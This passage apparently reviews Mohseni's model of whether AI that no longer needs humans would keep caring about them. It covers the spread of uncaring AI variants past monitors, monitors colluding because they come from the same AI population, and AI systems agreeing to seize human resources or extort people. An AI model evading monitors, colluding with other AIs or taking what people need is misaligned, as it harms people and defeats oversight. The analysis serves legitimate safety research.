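Even if one AI cares enough, its successors may not. Mohseni assumes that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If a caring variant leaves humans a share x_a and an uncaring one leaves nothing, the uncaring variant spreads when

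chance of detection × fraction of resources removed < x_a

Suppose x_a is 0.25 and monitors take half the resources of each uncaring variant they detect. If they detect 60 per cent of these variants, the expected loss is 0.30, which is more than x_a, so the variants die out. If they detect 40 per cent, the expected loss is 0.20 and the variants spread. Developers can also impose the loss by retiring a variant, as can customers by leaving it.

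Monitoring is less reliable if the monitors come from the same AI population, because uncaring monitors don't report uncaring variants. If the detection rate starts at 60 per cent, caring variants recover when uncaring ones make up less than a sixth of the population, but uncaring variants take over when they make up more.

In Lo and Zhao's model, caring could benefit an AI because people restored helpful systems after failures. In Mohseni's model, an AI that no longer needs people gets nothing in return for caring, so only sanctions can protect caring variants.

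When several AI systems care about humans, each benefits from what the others give people, so those that care less leave the giving to those that care more. The most generous systems then grow more slowly than the rest. Mohseni proves that if any system with resources cares too little about humans, the human share eventually falls to x_h or below, even if another system is generous.

Leverage is uneven among people too. If several identical groups can supply something AI needs, they undercut each other until the winner gets no more than its disagreement payoff. A group that alone controls a scarce input, such as advanced chips, can demand much more. In one of Mohseni's examples, a controlling group of 5 per cent of people stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until θ reaches 0.92. For everyone else to stay above their baseline, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when θ is only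 0.5. The gap arises because the example assumes that the others also have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If they matched the controlling group on both, they would need no care from the AI at θ = 0.5.

Control of chips could therefore protect people in general only if those who held it used it for everyone's benefit.

### Would people still have something to sell?

Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. He relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at every task. His argument applies if something limits the amount of AI but not the number of people.

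Suppose an hour of AI time is worth $1,000 in research, and the AI needs 0.2 hours to do what an accountant does in an hour. Giving the AI an hour of the accountant's work would take up $200 worth of research time, so an employer could pay the accountant up to $200 an hour to do it instead.

This fails if the resources that support the accountant could run more AI. If the land and energy that keep her alive for an hour could instead power an hour of AI time, they would produce $1,000 of research, while her work saves only $200. Mohseni notes that Smith recognises this exception. In Mohseni's terms, what human work adds (1 − θ) must exceed the share that humans need (x_h).

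Fortune (2026) describes a Yale economist's more hopeful model, in which average wages are higher after AI can do all human work, but labour's relative role shrinks. That result holds if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, so nobody in the model competes for the land or food that workers need. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage alone doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

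### Would people be cheap to keep?

Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a very rich AI wouldn't support everyone just because it could do so with a tiny part of its wealth. An AI that collected all of the Sun's energy would give up about 0.000000045 per cent of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it.

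That answers the argument if the AI doesn't care about people at all, but a little care might be enough if keeping people took few resources. Whether it is depends on a premise Mohseni calls *insatiable goals*, which says that as capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI relative to what it is worth to people. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameters with and without this premise. With it, 42 per cent of the combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9, and without it, none did. Mohseni chose the parameter ranges, so these figures aren't probabilities.

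Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect insatiable goals. Companies profit from systems that keep working on hard problems, and an AI with many goals probably has at least one that it could always advance a little further with more energy. Both reasons make it likely that some AI will want more resources. But the premise requires that the AI's use for resources keep growing faster than technology reduces the amount needed to support people, and the two reasons don't establish that.

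### Would an AI leave people alone?

In the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues that as people become less important, AI will find it easier to harm them but have less reason to. He compares people in that position to hunter-gatherers, who rarely stand in the way of anyone's goals today. He also thinks AI would create so much wealth that even if it extorted people, they would be better off than if it had never existed.

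Mohseni agrees that people keep their baseline if AI takes nothing they need. The relationship then no longer benefits both sides, but it doesn't harm people. The disagreement is over whether AI would want people's resources. People who lived on land that others wanted have often lost it, even when they posed no threat. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that an indifferent AI could use the energy stored in living things.

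Barnett illustrates this danger with the wild animals people harm as a side effect of clearing forests. He expects people to fare better because they can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. He also suggests that AI systems might protect weaker parties because each system could one day be weaker than a newer one. A commenter replies that selfish AI systems could agree among themselves to take what people own. Barnett's point about newer systems is still the most promising, since it gives AI a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on needing or caring about people. But it works only if newer systems would treat older ones according to how the older ones had treated humans.

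Wealth alone doesn't support his claim about extortion. In the earlier bargaining table, people can end up worse off than before even though AI makes resources four times as productive in their hands.

### Could institutions or habit preserve the bargain?

Chakraborty proposes that institutions keep the relationship between people and AI reciprocal, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI legal rights relies on courts and continued trade. In Mohseni's model, the gains from trade with people disappear as θ approaches 1, so the AI loses nothing by ending that trade. Courts could still protect people if the penalty for breaking the law were large enough. Once people can't enforce that penalty, another AI must, and people then depend on that AI's care for them. If AI instead remains a tool without goals of its own, people depend on whoever controls it.

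Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, have survived although most of their genes moved to the host's nucleus. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Domesticated animals that remain useful live on their owners' terms, and people hope for a better relationship than that with AI. People also protect some wild species because they care about them, without getting anything useful in return.

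### What the model assumes

Mohseni proves what follows if AI becomes independent of people, but assumes that greater capability will make it independent. New tasks for people could keep appearing, so exchange could last. Full independence would require AI and robots to run the whole supply chain for computing, including mines, power stations and chip factories. An AI could surpass people at research long before that. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking both AI's capability and how much of its labour, chips and power still depends on people.

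The model also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, its bargaining power grows and conflict does more harm to people, while the harm people can do to AI shrinks relative to its output. Most of the results assume people can't harm AI at all. The result about less caring variants assumes that variants spread faster when they keep more resources, which developers could prevent by choosing which variants to run.

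Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper as of early December 2026. One gap in the paper is that it allows the AI to care about humans but leaves out human care for the AI. Adding that care could make humans worse off. With κ = 10 and s = 4, people with a care weight above about 0.15 for the AI's output would voluntarily accept less than the quarter of resources that restores their baseline, because the AI would achieve much more with the rest. At κ = 100, a weight of 0.015 would be enough. People might also hesitate to halt an AI they were fond of, as the protests over GPT-4o suggest.
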